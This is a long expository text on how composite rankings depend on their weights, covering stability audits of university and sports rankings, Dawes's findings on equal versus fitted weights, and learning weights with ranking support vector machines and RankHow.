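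Saltelli and colleagues single out the employers' survey because its importance seems to be more than double its stated weight, but on the estimate above it contributed almost exactly what the publisher had promised. Its main effect was probably large because employers and academics admire many of the same universities, so one survey's result predicts much of the total score. Main effects show which single indicator best predicts a university's score, but effective weight seems the fairer test of whether a publisher kept its word about the weights.

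Paruolo and colleagues asked whether editors could choose weights that would make the main effects match the stated proportions. For both university rankings, some of the weights would have to be negative, which is impractical because a university could lose points for an achievement such as winning a Nobel Prize. Negative weights are needed because the indicators are correlated. If two standardised indicators have a correlation of 0.7, the second has a main effect about half as large as the first even when its weight is zero. To reduce that to a quarter, the editor would have to subtract 0.31 of the second indicator for every 1.00 of the first.

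Effective weights don't have this problem. In the same example, stated weights of 77 and 23 percent produce effective weights of 80 and 20. As long as no indicator exactly duplicates a combination of the others, editors can reach any positive target for the effective weights by choosing the right positive stated weights. They can therefore make an indicator contribute what they promise, even though they can't stop it from resembling the others.

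Paruolo and colleagues found a larger mismatch outside universities. The 2009 edition of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries, gave its four indicators weights from 11 to 33 percent, but their main effects were nearly equal. They call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". That fairly describes the weights' effect on the broad order of countries, but it is too strong for countries ranked close together. ARWU's indicators are almost as closely correlated as the index's, and moderate changes to its weights can still put MIT ahead of Stanford.

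### How many weights give the same order

To find out how far an order depends on its weights, one can ask how many other weights would have produced it. In Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2018), in *On Obtaining Stable Rankings*, the stability of a ranking $r$ is

$$\text{stability}(r) = \frac{\text{volume of the acceptable weights that produce } r}{\text{volume of all acceptable weights}}$$

The compiler decides which weights are acceptable, such as all positive weights or only those close to the published ones. In the hiring example, the order A, B, C holds for any aptitude weight between 25 and 75 percent, which is half of the possible range. Asudeh and colleagues measure weights by angle instead, because only their ratio matters, and by that measure the share is 59 percent. With many indicators, a computer estimates the share by drawing acceptable weights at random and counting how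 often they reproduce the ranking.

Their first audit was of CSMetrics, a website that ranks computer science institutions by two indicators: the citations that a department's papers have received, $M$, and a prediction of future citations, $P$. The score is $M^{\alpha}P^{1-\alpha}$, so its logarithm is a weighted sum of $\log M$ and $\log P$, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. CSMetrics sets $\alpha$ to 0.3 by default. Varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 produces 336 different rankings of the top 100 institutions.

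The published ranking had a stability of 0.32 percent and was the 108th most stable of the 336. The most stable one covered about 2 percent of the range, at an $\alpha$ of around 0.61. In that ranking, Cornell replaced Toronto in the top ten and Northeastern rose from 40th to 35th. Much smaller changes in $\alpha$ also reorder the list, with 22 different rankings between about 0.26 and 0.34.

Asudeh and colleagues present this as evidence of instability, and the exact order is unstable. But the average stability of 336 rankings must be 0.30 percent, so the published one is ordinary, and 108th place puts it in the top third. Nothing suggests that CSMetrics picked its weights to favour anyone. A list of 100 departments contains 4,950 pairs, and swapping any pair makes a new ranking, so any long list with close scores will do badly on this test.

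The second audit concerned FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams, which added up results from four years, with a weight of 1 for the current year and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for each earlier year in turn. Asudeh and colleagues considered only weights very close to these. Raising the second year's weight from 0.50 to 0.54, for instance, would alone nearly reach their limit. Even within this range, the official ranking of the top 100 teams was not among the 100 most stable rankings. The most stable ranking placed Mexico above Tunisia, reversing their official order.

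FIFA used the ranking to seed the draw for the 2018 World Cup, and the researchers question whether it should have relied on one so unstable. Their criticism is only half convincing, because a draw sorts teams into a few pots. A swap between two teams matters only if it moves them between pots, which can give a team a much harder group. The audit counts every swap as a complete failure to reproduce the ranking, even one within a pot. FIFA changed its method in 2018 and now adjusts each team's points after every match, so the finding applies only to the old formula.

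### Which universities can come first

In *How Reliable are University Rankings?*, Dasdan, Van Lare and Zivaljevic (2020) counted how many of 609 American institutions some set of weights would put at the top. They used public data from 1995 because the big publishers do not release the full data behind their current lists. Their 11 indicators included the rejection rate, the graduation rate and the share of alumni who donate.

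For each university, they set up a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. The weights had to be at least zero and add up to 1, and the university's score had to be at least as high as that of each of the other 608. A university could come first if the program found such weights, which it did for 45 universities when ties for first place counted and for 28 when the winner had to lead by a small margin. A later table in the same paper lists 27.

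Any university with the best value on a single indicator can come first, or at least tie, if that indicator gets all the weight. To avoid such lopsided weights, Dasdan and colleagues looked for the most even weights that would put a university first. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) came first with equal weights of 9.1 percent, and Harvard came first with weights between 8.6 and 9.9 percent.

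They think the other weights they found would also look reasonable to a human judge, which is hard to accept for most of the list. To put Emory University first, the program had to give 71 percent of the weight to two indicators, the share of faculty with PhDs and the number of faculty per student, and none to six others. Rice University needed 94 percent on three indicators. The University of Pennsylvania, which came tenth with equal weights in one version of their ranking, couldn't come first with any weights.

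The same researchers also ran 10,000 rankings with random weights. Caltech came first in 55 percent of them, Harvard in 42 percent, and other universities in the remaining 3 or 4 percent. So although more than two dozen universities can come first, one of these two nearly always does. Which of the two does better depends on the weights and on what one means by doing better. Caltech came first more often, but Harvard had the better average rank, 1.8 against 2.6, and never fell below 16th, while Caltech once fell to 49th.

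### Distinguishing a swap from a change of leader

The original measure of stability gives a ranking no credit for weights that change it in any way. Chen and Jagadish replace this all-or-nothing rule with partial credit. The user first defines a distance $d$ between two rankings, which is zero if the differences don't matter and larger the more they do. General stability is then the average of

$$e^{-d(r_0,\, r)}$$

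over all acceptable weights, where $r_0$ is the published ranking and $r$ is the one that the other weights produce. A distance of zero earns full credit, a distance of $\log 2$ earns half, and an infinite distance earns none. If every change has an infinite distance, the measure is the same as the old one.

One of their tests used 30 universities from the Center for World University Rankings, another publisher, with equal weights on eight indicators. Only ten of two million random sets of weights reproduced the full order, a stability of five in a million. Yet the same five universities, led by Harvard and MIT, filled the top five in 69 percent of the draws, and at least four of them stayed there in 98 percent. A student can therefore rely on this list far more for identifying the leading universities than for the full order.

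Chen and Jagadish also report a general stability of 0.99 for this ranking, using a distance measure that gives each position half the weight of the one above it. This makes the ranking look more stable than it is, because swapping the top two universities loses only 22 percent of the credit, and even a completely different order would earn about a third. A count of how often the top five stay the same is easier to judge, and harder for a publisher to improve by choosing a lenient distance measure.

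Another test varied the weights slightly around equal values for 500 universities from the QS ranking. The top 100 contained exactly the same universities in only 7 percent of the draws, but on average 98 of the original 100 remained. A government that recognises degrees from the top 100 would get nearly the same list each time, but the one or two universities that drop out might lose that recognition because of a weight nobody had a strong reason to choose.

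The distance between two rankings can also be measured by the decisions that depend on them. The National Basketball Association (NBA) honours 15 players each season in three teams of five. Chen and Jagadish took a ranking of 30 players by five statistics and gave full credit when all three teams stayed the same, half credit when the same 15 players won but some changed teams, and none otherwise. The general stability was 0.037. The same 15 players won in 6 percent of the draws, and all three teams were unchanged in 1 percent. This shows that changing the weights can change the decision as well as the order, but the draws covered all positive weights, including many that no basketball expert would accept, so the result is little guide to the effect of small disagreements between sensible judges.

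### How secure one item's place is

A university that objects to its rank usually cares about its own place rather than the whole order. *Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell and Moskovitch, 2026) develops a measure for this, which varies one item's data while keeping the formula and its weights fixed.

The user sets a range of reasonable changes, such as a few publications more or fewer, and a number of places $k$ that the item may move. A change is safe if it and every change that is no larger on any indicator would move the item at most $k$ places. Local stability is the share of the range that is safe.

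Campbell applied the measure to CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their publications at major conferences. Carnegie Mellon was first and the University of Illinois second, and no reasonable change to either department's own record would have changed its rank. Lower down, the scores were much closer, in what Campbell calls a dense region. Georgia Tech was fifth with a score of 11.58, followed by Stanford with 11.56, Michigan with 11.26 and Washington with 11.13. Georgia Tech would have dropped to eighth with one fewer publication in computer systems, counted after dividing credit among co-authors. A student choosing among these four departments might as well ignore their ranks and compare locations or research groups.

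A second test used a formula that an algorithm had learned for ranking NBA players in the 2023–24 season. Nikola Jokić was first, with a local stability of only 0.02 when $k$ was zero. Adding ten points to his season total of 2,085, taking away three rebounds and making tiny changes to three other statistics would have moved him to second. Extra points would normally count in a player's favour, so the result is a reason to doubt the formula as much as Jokić's lead.

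Joel Embiid's place was insecure even when $k$ was large. He had played just 39 games because of injuries, and very small changes in the data pushed him out of the top ten. Campbell concludes that the formula had overfitted, adapting to a peculiarity of Embiid's record instead of a general pattern. A weighted sum with assigned weights can't fail in quite this way, because a tiny change in its indicators makes only a tiny change in the score. An item can fall many places only if many others have almost the same score. Scores from more flexible learned formulas can jump, and anyone who uses such a formula should check for this.

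A ranking can have high global stability and low local stability. Campbell built a list of ten items, each beating the next by one point on every indicator. No positive weights can change that order, so its stability under changes of weight is perfect. But small changes in an item's data easily close a one-point gap, and no item had a local stability above 0.08 unless $k$ covered the whole list. A publisher could make the same ranking look stable or unstable by reporting only one measure.

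### Searching for weights that meet a fairness condition

If many nearby sets of weights are equally defensible, a compiler can use another standard to choose among them. *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* (Asudeh and Jagadish, 2019) proposes using fairness. The compiler states a condition, such as a minimum number of people from each group among the winners. A computer then draws many sets of weights close to the original ones and checks the ranking each set produces. The compiler can adopt the closest set that meets the condition.

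The paper's example is an estate agency whose owner randomly assigned staff to offices in Chicago and Detroit. The owner wants to promote the best three of six agents and considers sales and customer satisfaction about equally important. The table puts the paper's figures on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Agent | Office | Sales | Satisfaction | Score at 50 and 50 | Score at 45 and 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
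| 6 | Chicago | 61 | 79 | 70.0 | 70.90 |
| 4 | Chicago | 70 | 68 | 69.0 | 68.90 |
| 2 | Chicago | 72 | 65 | 68.5 | 68.15 |
| 3 | Detroit | 58 | 78 | 68.0 | 69.00 |
| 5 | Detroit | 53 | 82 | 67.5 | 68.95 |
| 1 | Detroit | 63 | 71 | 67.0 | 67.40 |

With equal weights, all three promotions go to Chicago. Asudeh reports that weights of 1.1 for sales and 0.9 for satisfaction would promote one agent from Detroit, but an arithmetical error in the paper makes Agent 3's score too high. With the correct score, Chicago still gets all three promotions. Lowering the weight on sales does promote agents from Detroit. If it falls from 50 to 48 percent, Agent 3 replaces Agent 2, and at 45 percent, as in the last column, Detroit gets two of the three promotions.

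An owner who had no reason to prefer 50 percent to 48 gives up very little to include Detroit. The method also applies the same rules to everyone, since nobody gets extra points for working in a particular office. But Agent 2 loses a promotion because of the change and is entitled to know that the owner changed the weights to get a result that included both offices. Agent 2 may reply that, to be fair, the owner should set the weights before anyone sees who wins.

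Dasdan and colleagues used almost the same kind of search to put a chosen university first. A compiler could look for weights that favour a friend or a paying client, then describe them as a sensible balance of sales and satisfaction. Outsiders who see only the final weights can't tell whether the compiler was seeking fairness or favouring someone. They would need to see the original weights, the fairness condition and the range of weights the compiler was willing to consider, preferably in a statement published before the search.

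### Whether an unstable ranking is arbitrary

Asudeh and colleagues argue that if small changes in the weights can alter a ranking, nobody should have much confidence that it is correct. They add that if only a very small range of weights produces the ranking, that may be a sign that someone engineered it. Dasdan and colleagues go further and conclude that such rankings can't be trusted as authoritative.

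The argument also assumes that the compiler had no good reason to prefer the published weights to nearby ones. This is usually true of university rankings. Barari and colleagues found little rationale for the precise percentages, and if an editor can't say why a weight is 20 percent instead of 18, a lead that disappears at 18 is arbitrary. In sport, the assumption can be false. Suppose thousands of game results show that the weight that predicts best is between 0.73 and 0.74, and that two teams would change places at 0.75. The order is sensitive to the weight, but the evidence still supports that order. Whether the order is justified then depends on how precisely the data determine the weight. Learned weights can shift when an algorithm estimates them again, as happened with U.S. hospital ratings, and those shifts may change a ranking that small manual changes did not.

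Even where a ranking changes with the weights, only the parts that change are in doubt, not the whole list. Under random weights, either Caltech or Harvard almost always came first. Their order depended largely on the weights one preferred, as did the exact membership of the top 100 in the QS data.

The reverse inference, that a stable ranking is correct, is worse. A compiler could make a ranking perfectly stable by entering the same indicator eight times under different names, since no weights would then change the order. Asudeh and colleagues warn that stability "cannot be the only criterion", because the most stable ranking may require weights that its producer finds unreasonable. In their computer science audit, the most stable ranking roughly doubles the weight on citations that departments have already received. A compiler who wants to reward promising new research would have to abandon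 that aim to raise the stability from 0.3 to 2 percent.

Publishers could show the uncertainty instead of trying to remove it. The U.S. National Research Council once gave each doctoral programme a range of possible ranks. Dasdan and colleagues suggest grouping universities by the best rank that any weights can give them, but this favours specialists too much. The University of Texas at Austin, 93rd with equal weights in their data, would join Caltech and Harvard in the top group, while Pennsylvania, in tenth place, would fall into a lower group. Ranges based only on weights that the publisher considers reasonable would avoid this problem.

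Such tests would be most useful to institutions just outside a cut-off. Asudeh and colleagues imagine Cornell ranking 11th in CSMetrics and asking the compilers to justify their choice of $\alpha$. Cornell could make a strong case, because the website lets any visitor change $\alpha$ and see the new order. A college that narrowly misses the top 50 in U.S. News can't do the same, because the publisher doesn't release all the data behind its scores.

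## Graduate admissions experiments: fitted weights against equal weights

In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that weights fitted to data can predict worse than unfitted weights. Much of the evidence came from graduate admissions. An admissions committee combines test scores and grades much as a ranking combines its indicators, but researchers can check a few years later how the students did. This gives them an outcome to fit weights to, which university rankings lack.

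### Dawes's comparisons

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared four ways of turning indicators into a prediction. In the first, human judges forecast the outcome from the indicators. The second used regression to estimate how much weight the judges had given each indicator, then applied those weights to every case. The third fitted regression weights to the outcome itself and tested them on cases left out of the fitting (cross-validation). The fourth used equal or random weights, set without using the outcomes, after someone had decided whether each indicator should raise or lower the prediction.

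Dawes reported five comparisons:

- **Psychiatric patients.** Twenty-nine clinical psychologists tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. The target was the later diagnosis of 861 patients.
- **Illinois students, judged twice.** The target was the first-year grade average of 90 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois. The 10 indicators included test scores, college grades and ratings by peers. Eighty Illinois graduate students made forecasts, and so did 41 at the University of Oregon.
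- **Oregon students.** The target was the faculty's rating, from 1 to 5, of 111 graduate students. The three indicators were a score on the Graduate Record Examination (a standard admissions test), undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The judges were the admissions committee.
- **Ellipses.** People in a laboratory estimated the value of ellipses from their size, eccentricity and greyness. The experimenters had assigned the values by a formula.

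The table gives the correlation of each kind of prediction with the outcome. The last column shows the highest correlation any weights could reach on the same cases.

| Outcome | Judges | Model of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Cross-validated regression | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
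| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

The models of the judges beat the judges every time. Dawes had once argued that this was because a model captures an expert's principles and leaves out fatigue and boredom. Dawes (1972) withdrew that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing "I was wrong." A research assistant had drawn 10,000 sets of random weights for each dataset, and in all the admissions comparisons these random weights did better on average than weights taken from the judges. Equal weights did better still, and in those comparisons they also beat regression.

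The committee's correlation of .19 is weak evidence against committees. Only 23 of the 111 students had comparable committee ratings, so the correlation has a standard error of about 0.2. The committee had also rejected the applicants it rated lowest, which leaves less variation for its ratings to explain. The Illinois evidence is much stronger because none of the 80 judges there predicted better than equal weights.

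### Why fitting can make weights worse

Suppose a department predicts performance from a test score and a grade average, both standardised and uncorrelated with each other, and the true weights are 0.4 and 0.2. If the department uses weights $a$ and $b$, its score has a correlation with performance of

$$r = \frac{0.4a + 0.2b}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

The true weights give a correlation of .447 and equal weights give .424. But the department has to estimate the weights from past students. The two indicators leave 80 percent of the variance unexplained, so each estimate has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{0.8/n}$, which is 0.2 with 20 students and 0.04 with 500. The table shows what happens when both estimates are off by one standard error.

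| Error in the two weights | Weights from 20 students | Correlation | Weights from 500 students | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both too high | 0.6 and 0.4 | .444 | 0.44 and 0.24 | .447 |
| First too high, second too low | 0.6 and 0 | .400 | 0.44 and 0.16 | .444 |
| First too low, second too high | 0.2 and 0.4 | .358 | 0.36 and 0.24 | .444 |
| Both too low | 0.2 and 0 | .400 | 0.36 and 0.16 | .447 |

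With 20 students, three of the four fitted formulas do worse than equal weights because they overfit, meaning their weights reflect chance features of those 20 students. With 500 students, all four do better than equal weights, but only by about .02.

Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991), in *Comparing the Predictive Powers of Alternative Multiple Regression Models*, give a formula for the point at which regression overtakes. A model with $t$ estimated parameters should predict better than a restricted one with $m$ if

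$$P_t^2 - P_m^2 > \frac{(1 - P_t^2)(t - m)}{n}$$

where $P^2$ is the share of the variance that each model would explain in the whole population and $n$ is the number of cases. In the example the left side is 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02. Regression estimates one more parameter than equal weighting, which needs only an overall scale, so it wins with more than 40 students.

Most of Dawes's results also fit the formula. With the adjustment for sample size that Hagerty and Srinivasan recommend, the correlations above give break-even points of about 92 patients, 93 Illinois students and 30 Oregon students. Regression clearly outperformed equal weights in the sample of 861 patients, and the two methods performed nearly equally well in the sample of 90 Illinois students.

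Dawes blamed too few cases per indicator wherever equal weights beat regression. That is plausible for Illinois but doesn't fit the Oregon result. The Oregon weights came from half of the 111 students, which should have been enough for regression to finish slightly ahead, but its correlation was .38 against .48 for equal weights. An unlucky split may fully explain the gap, since a correlation measured on the other half has a standard error of about 0.12.

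### Why equal weights lose so little

Equal weights are usually an adequate substitute for fitted weights because different weightings of the same indicators produce similar scores. Dawes points out that $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of .80 even when $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, and .93 when $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of .5.

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to calculate the loss from using equal weights. If the true weights of $k$ uncorrelated indicators are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, then by the paper's theorem, using 0.5 for all of them loses on average less than $k/96$ of the variance. The proof contains a slip, and the correct figure is $k/48$. The theorem also covers very few cases, because four uncorrelated indicators with such weights would on average explain more than 100 percent of the variance. With three, the loss is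 about 6 percent, which is modest but hardly supports Wainer's conclusion that prediction very rarely calls for unequal weights.

Most of the useful information is in the direction of each indicator. Weights that were random except for their direction still reached between 65 and 74 percent of the best possible correlation for the patients and the two groups of students. That direction comes from human knowledge. Dawes cites a study in which doctors coded the biopsies of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the disease's overall severity. The ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did, so the doctors knew which features to look for but combined them poorly.

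An indicator can correlate positively with the outcome and still have a negative best weight. Suppose two indicators have correlations of .5 and .2 with the outcome and .7 with each other. The best weights are 0.71 and −0.29, which give a correlation of .54 with the outcome, compared with .38 for equal weights. So correlated indicators make equal weights safe only if the best weights are all positive. A public ranking could hardly use the negative weight anyway.

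### When learned weights should win

Dawes thought regression needed 15 or 20 cases per indicator to beat equal weights. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, set a much higher threshold. They drew small samples from large real and synthetic datasets, derived weights from each sample, and tested the weights on the full dataset. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018) quotes their advice to avoid regression weights unless there are more than 100 cases per indicator or the error is likely to be extremely small. The notes object that this is a blanket rule rather than an explanation, and that more data should always permit a more complex model.

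The objection seems right, because the break-even point depends heavily on how unequal the true weights are. In the example above it was 40 students, not the 200 that the rule would require. With true weights of 0.5 and 0, it would be about 6. With two equal true weights, regression would never overtake equal weights. Anyone who simulates populations with nearly equal true weights will therefore find that regression needs very large samples.

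Later simulations support this. Ayres (2020), in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights*, found that regression improved relative to equal weights as the indicators differed more in their correlation with the outcome, and probably also as samples grew. Ayres also cites a 1972 study by Claudy in which equal weights outperformed regression in 16 of 18 simulated populations when there were only 20 cases. *Simpler Isn't Better*, a partial replication of Dana and Dawes from Vanderbilt University, restricted the simulations to values plausible in the social sciences. It recommends keeping regression except in the very rare case of strong prior knowledge of how the variables are related. According to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019), Pruzek and Frederick were already arguing in 1978 that equal weights help only in very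 limited situations.

Regression needs more cases when the target is badly measured. If noise in the performance ratings halved the variance that the indicators could explain, the break-even point in the example would rise from 40 students to 90.

Learned weights also depend on the future resembling the past. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider a flexible model that has learned a nonlinear rule in one environment, such as one hospital or period. They prove that, under simple conditions, using the rule in another environment increases the error unless at least half of it carries over. The same algebra applies to unequal weights. Suppose the true weights are 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.3 plus and minus 0.1. If a change in the curriculum moved them to 0.34 and 0.26, less than half of the difference would remain, and a department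 would do better using 0.3 for both than using the old weights, even if it had estimated those perfectly. Lin and colleagues caution that the research on equal weights does not by itself show that simple rules generally hold up better in new environments.

### Tests with modern methods

*Simple Regression Models* (2017) reports a test on 60 real datasets in which simple models such as equal weighting routinely beat state-of-the-art regression, especially when there were few cases to learn from. At least one simple model did well on nearly every dataset, but none did well on all of them, so someone with a single dataset would have to know in advance which simple model to pick.

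A compiler can also combine the two approaches instead of switching from one to the other, as the U.S. government did when it returned to equal weights in its hospital ratings. Ridge regression, a standard defence against overfitting, pulls the fitted weights towards zero. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, pull them towards equal weights instead, by choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

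$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \theta \, \lVert w - w_{\text{equal}} \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second measures how far they are from equal. If $\theta$ is zero, the result is ordinary regression. As $\theta$ grows, the weights approach equality. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested this method on 20 datasets, using only 50 training examples at a time. The method predicted well at every value of $\theta$, while ridge regression got worse at high values. It looks like the sensible default for a compiler with a good target and few cases, although someone still has to choose $\theta$.

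Sometimes no method predicts much. A dean once dismissed Dawes's improvement in the correlation from .2 to .4, saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16 percent of the variance was better than explaining 4, and that nobody had shown that the rest could be predicted. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, lend some support to that reply. They used data on American children up to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, the best models typically did little better than an extremely simple benchmark.

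### Accuracy, fairness and individual places

Dawes considered accuracy an ethical matter. A young woman had complained that a psychology department rejected her on "mere numbers", without an interview. Dawes answered that an interview would not have told the department what she was like either. A committee that admits a low scorer for some special talent also turns away a higher scorer whose talents nobody looked into. This is a good argument against unaided judgement, but it doesn't help us choose between two formulas that predict equally well and admit different people.

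Predicting faculty ratings accurately does not help if the ratings are unfair. The Oregon faculty rated only the students they felt comfortable rating. If they undervalued some kind of student, weights fitted to their ratings could do the same, and a larger sample would reproduce the prejudice more precisely.

Equal weights are not neutral either. Dawes praises a project in which the researchers Hammond and Adelman helped Denver choose ammunition for its police. Policymakers couldn't agree how to weigh stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, so the researchers weighted each at one-third. The city council accepted the bullet that scored highest. But the ballistics experts' ratings of the two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights put about two-thirds of the total on avoiding harm. That may have been the right priority, but it was what the two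 sides had been arguing about.

Two weightings can also produce similar scores but rank individual institutions very differently. Suppose the scores of 400 universities under two weightings follow a bell curve and have a correlation of .99. Someone interested in prediction would treat the weightings as interchangeable, but a university in the middle of the list would typically move about 23 places between them, roughly as far as Stevens Institute of Technology rose in the 2027 U.S. News edition. With a correlation of .80, as between $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$, about a fifth of all pairs of universities would change order.

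## Learning weights from an existing ranking with support vector machines and exact search

Dawes had grades and faculty ratings to fit weights to, but often the only record is a ranked list, such as last year's edition of a university ranking or the result of a panel's vote. An algorithm can use the list as the target and look for weights that reproduce it. The ranking support vector machine, which dates from around 2000, does this approximately. RankHow, which three computer scientists first described in 2024, searches for the weights that match the list as closely as possible.

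### From a ranked list to a set of weights

An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes of items, such as spam and legitimate email, by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. The ranking version does the same with pairs of items.

It starts by breaking the list into ordered pairs. A list of 3 candidates gives 3 pairs, and a list of 400 universities gives 79,800. For each pair in which item $i$ ranks above item $j$, it subtracts $j$'s indicators from $i$'s. As before, weights $w$ order the pair correctly if the weighted sum of these differences, $w \cdot (x_i - x_j)$, is positive.

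The support vector machine requires a sum of at least 1 for every pair. Any weights that order every pair correctly can be scaled up to meet this condition, so it selects the smallest weights that do. Small weights can produce sums of 1 only if they point in a direction in which the items are far apart, which is what a wide margin means here.

To cope with conflicting pairs, the machine lets each pair fall short by an amount $\xi_{ij}$, at a price:

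$$\min_{w,\,\xi} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum \xi_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (x_i - x_j) \ge 1 - \xi_{ij}, \quad \xi_{ij} \ge 0$$

A pair with a gap of 0.6 is in the right order but has a shortfall of 0.4, while a pair with a gap of −0.3 is in the wrong order and has a shortfall of 1.3. The user chooses $C$, which sets how heavily to penalise shortfalls relative to large weights. Minimising the number of reversed pairs would be a more natural goal, but *Training linear ranking SVMs in linearithmic time using red-black trees* (2010) notes that doing so directly is computationally intractable. Since every reversed pair has a shortfall above 1, the total shortfall is at least as large as the number of reversed pairs, so keeping the total low also keeps that number low.

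### Where the method came from and what followed it

Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer set out the method in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999) and followed it with a book chapter, *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression* (2000). One of their tests used 107 medical documents, each graded as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant to a question about hormone therapy. Trained on 6 to 24 of the documents, the method ordered the rest better than a support vector machine that treated the three grades as unrelated classes.

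In the best-known application, *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims trained a support vector machine on the links that people clicked. After training on a couple of hundred examples, the resulting search engine gave one group of users better results than Google did.

Later researchers adjusted which pairs the machine learns from. *Aligning Subjective Ratings in Clinical Decision Making* (2020) learns weights for symptoms from physicians' ratings of their patients, using only pairs of patients whose ratings differ by some minimum amount. This is sensible when ratings are roughly right. *Support vector comparison machines* (2014) proposes a machine that learns from ties, which the standard version ignores. This would matter for a target like the U.S. News list, which has many ties.

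The general scheme is still in use. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the typical approach as learning a scoring function, fixing it, and then sorting new items by their scores. The function can be far more complicated than a weighted sum. Nian et al. (2026) have large language models write and revise the ranking program itself, guided by an evaluator that scores each version. An advantage of a weighted sum for a public ranking is that the people on the list can read it.

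### The hiring committee again

Suppose the hiring committee from Chen and Jagadish has ranked B first, A second and C third, without explaining how. The candidates' scores for aptitude and experience are A (97, 95), B (99, 89) and C (84, 94). With non-negative weights, B beats A only if aptitude gets more than 75 percent of the weight, and every such weighting also puts C last. The committee's ranking is therefore reproduced exactly by 76 percent on aptitude and 24 percent on experience, but also by 100 percent on aptitude and none on experience.

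These two weightings would rank some new applicants differently. Suppose one applicant scores 90 on aptitude and 100 on the other measure, while another scores 92 and 80. The first ranks higher if aptitude has a weight of 76 percent, but the second ranks higher at any weight above about 91 percent. We can't tell from the committee's list which applicant the committee would prefer. A list with more candidates would narrow the range of possible weights, but usually not to a single point. Chen and Jagadish show that the weights that produce a given ranking form a convex region, so the average of any two weightings that fit will also fit.

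The support vector machine selects the answer with the smallest weights. If $C$ is large enough to rule out shortfalls, those weights are 0.0875 for aptitude and −0.1375 for experience.

| Pair | Difference in aptitude | Difference in experience | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B above A | 2 | −6 | 1.0 |
| A above C | 13 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B above C | 15 | −5 | 2.0 |

The formula reproduces the list with a clear margin between candidates, but it penalises experience. B leads A by only 2 points of aptitude and trails by 6 points of experience, so the easiest way to put B clearly ahead is to give experience a negative weight. An applicant with C's aptitude of 84 and an experience score of 50 would beat all three candidates. Converting the scores to z-scores first doesn't help, because the support vector machine then finds the same formula in different units.

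No committee would want to penalize experience, but the three candidates' data don't rule it out. Someone who knows that experience is supposed to be an advantage has to require both weights to be at least zero. The support vector machine then returns 0.5 for aptitude and 0 for experience, which removes the penalty but also drops experience from the formula.

If the committee wants experience to count, it has to set a minimum weight for it. With a minimum of 10 percent, the machine returns weights of 90 and 10, and with a minimum of 20 percent, it returns 80 and 20. At 25 percent, B and A tie and the target order becomes impossible. The learned weight on experience is therefore the minimum the committee chose, and the data only require it to be below 25 percent, though a press release could still describe these weights as learned from the committee's past decisions.

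An example with three candidates is extreme, but the problem also occurs in real rankings. Some measures in the U.S. hospital star ratings had negative loadings.

### Searching for the best formula with RankHow

The support vector machine minimises shortfalls in score, which are only loosely related to how many places an item is out of position. *Finding Linear Explanations for a Given Ranking* (Chen, Manolios and Riedewald, 2024) works with positions directly. Its system, first called RankExplain, is called RankHow in later versions. Northeastern University lists a version from a 2025 database conference.

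For every two items $s$ and $r$, the program defines a variable $\delta_{sr}$ that is 1 if $s$ has the higher score and 0 otherwise. The rank of $r$ is then 1 plus the number of items that beat it. If $\pi(r)$ is its place on the published list, RankHow looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{r \in \text{top } k} \left| \, 1 + \sum_{s \ne r} \delta_{sr} - \pi(r) \, \right|$$

The error is the total number of places by which the top $k$ items are out of position. Items further down affect it only if they score above one of the top $k$. A commercial solver searches for the weights, and if it finishes, the weights it finds are guaranteed to have the lowest possible error. A faster test checks only whether any weights reproduce the top of the list exactly.

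All the weights must be at least zero and add up to 1. Before the search, the user reverses the sign of any indicator that should lower the score, so a person still supplies the direction of every indicator, as in Dawes's equal-weight models. Users can also cap a weight, keep one group of indicators from outweighing another, or require a particular item to be within a few places of its published rank.

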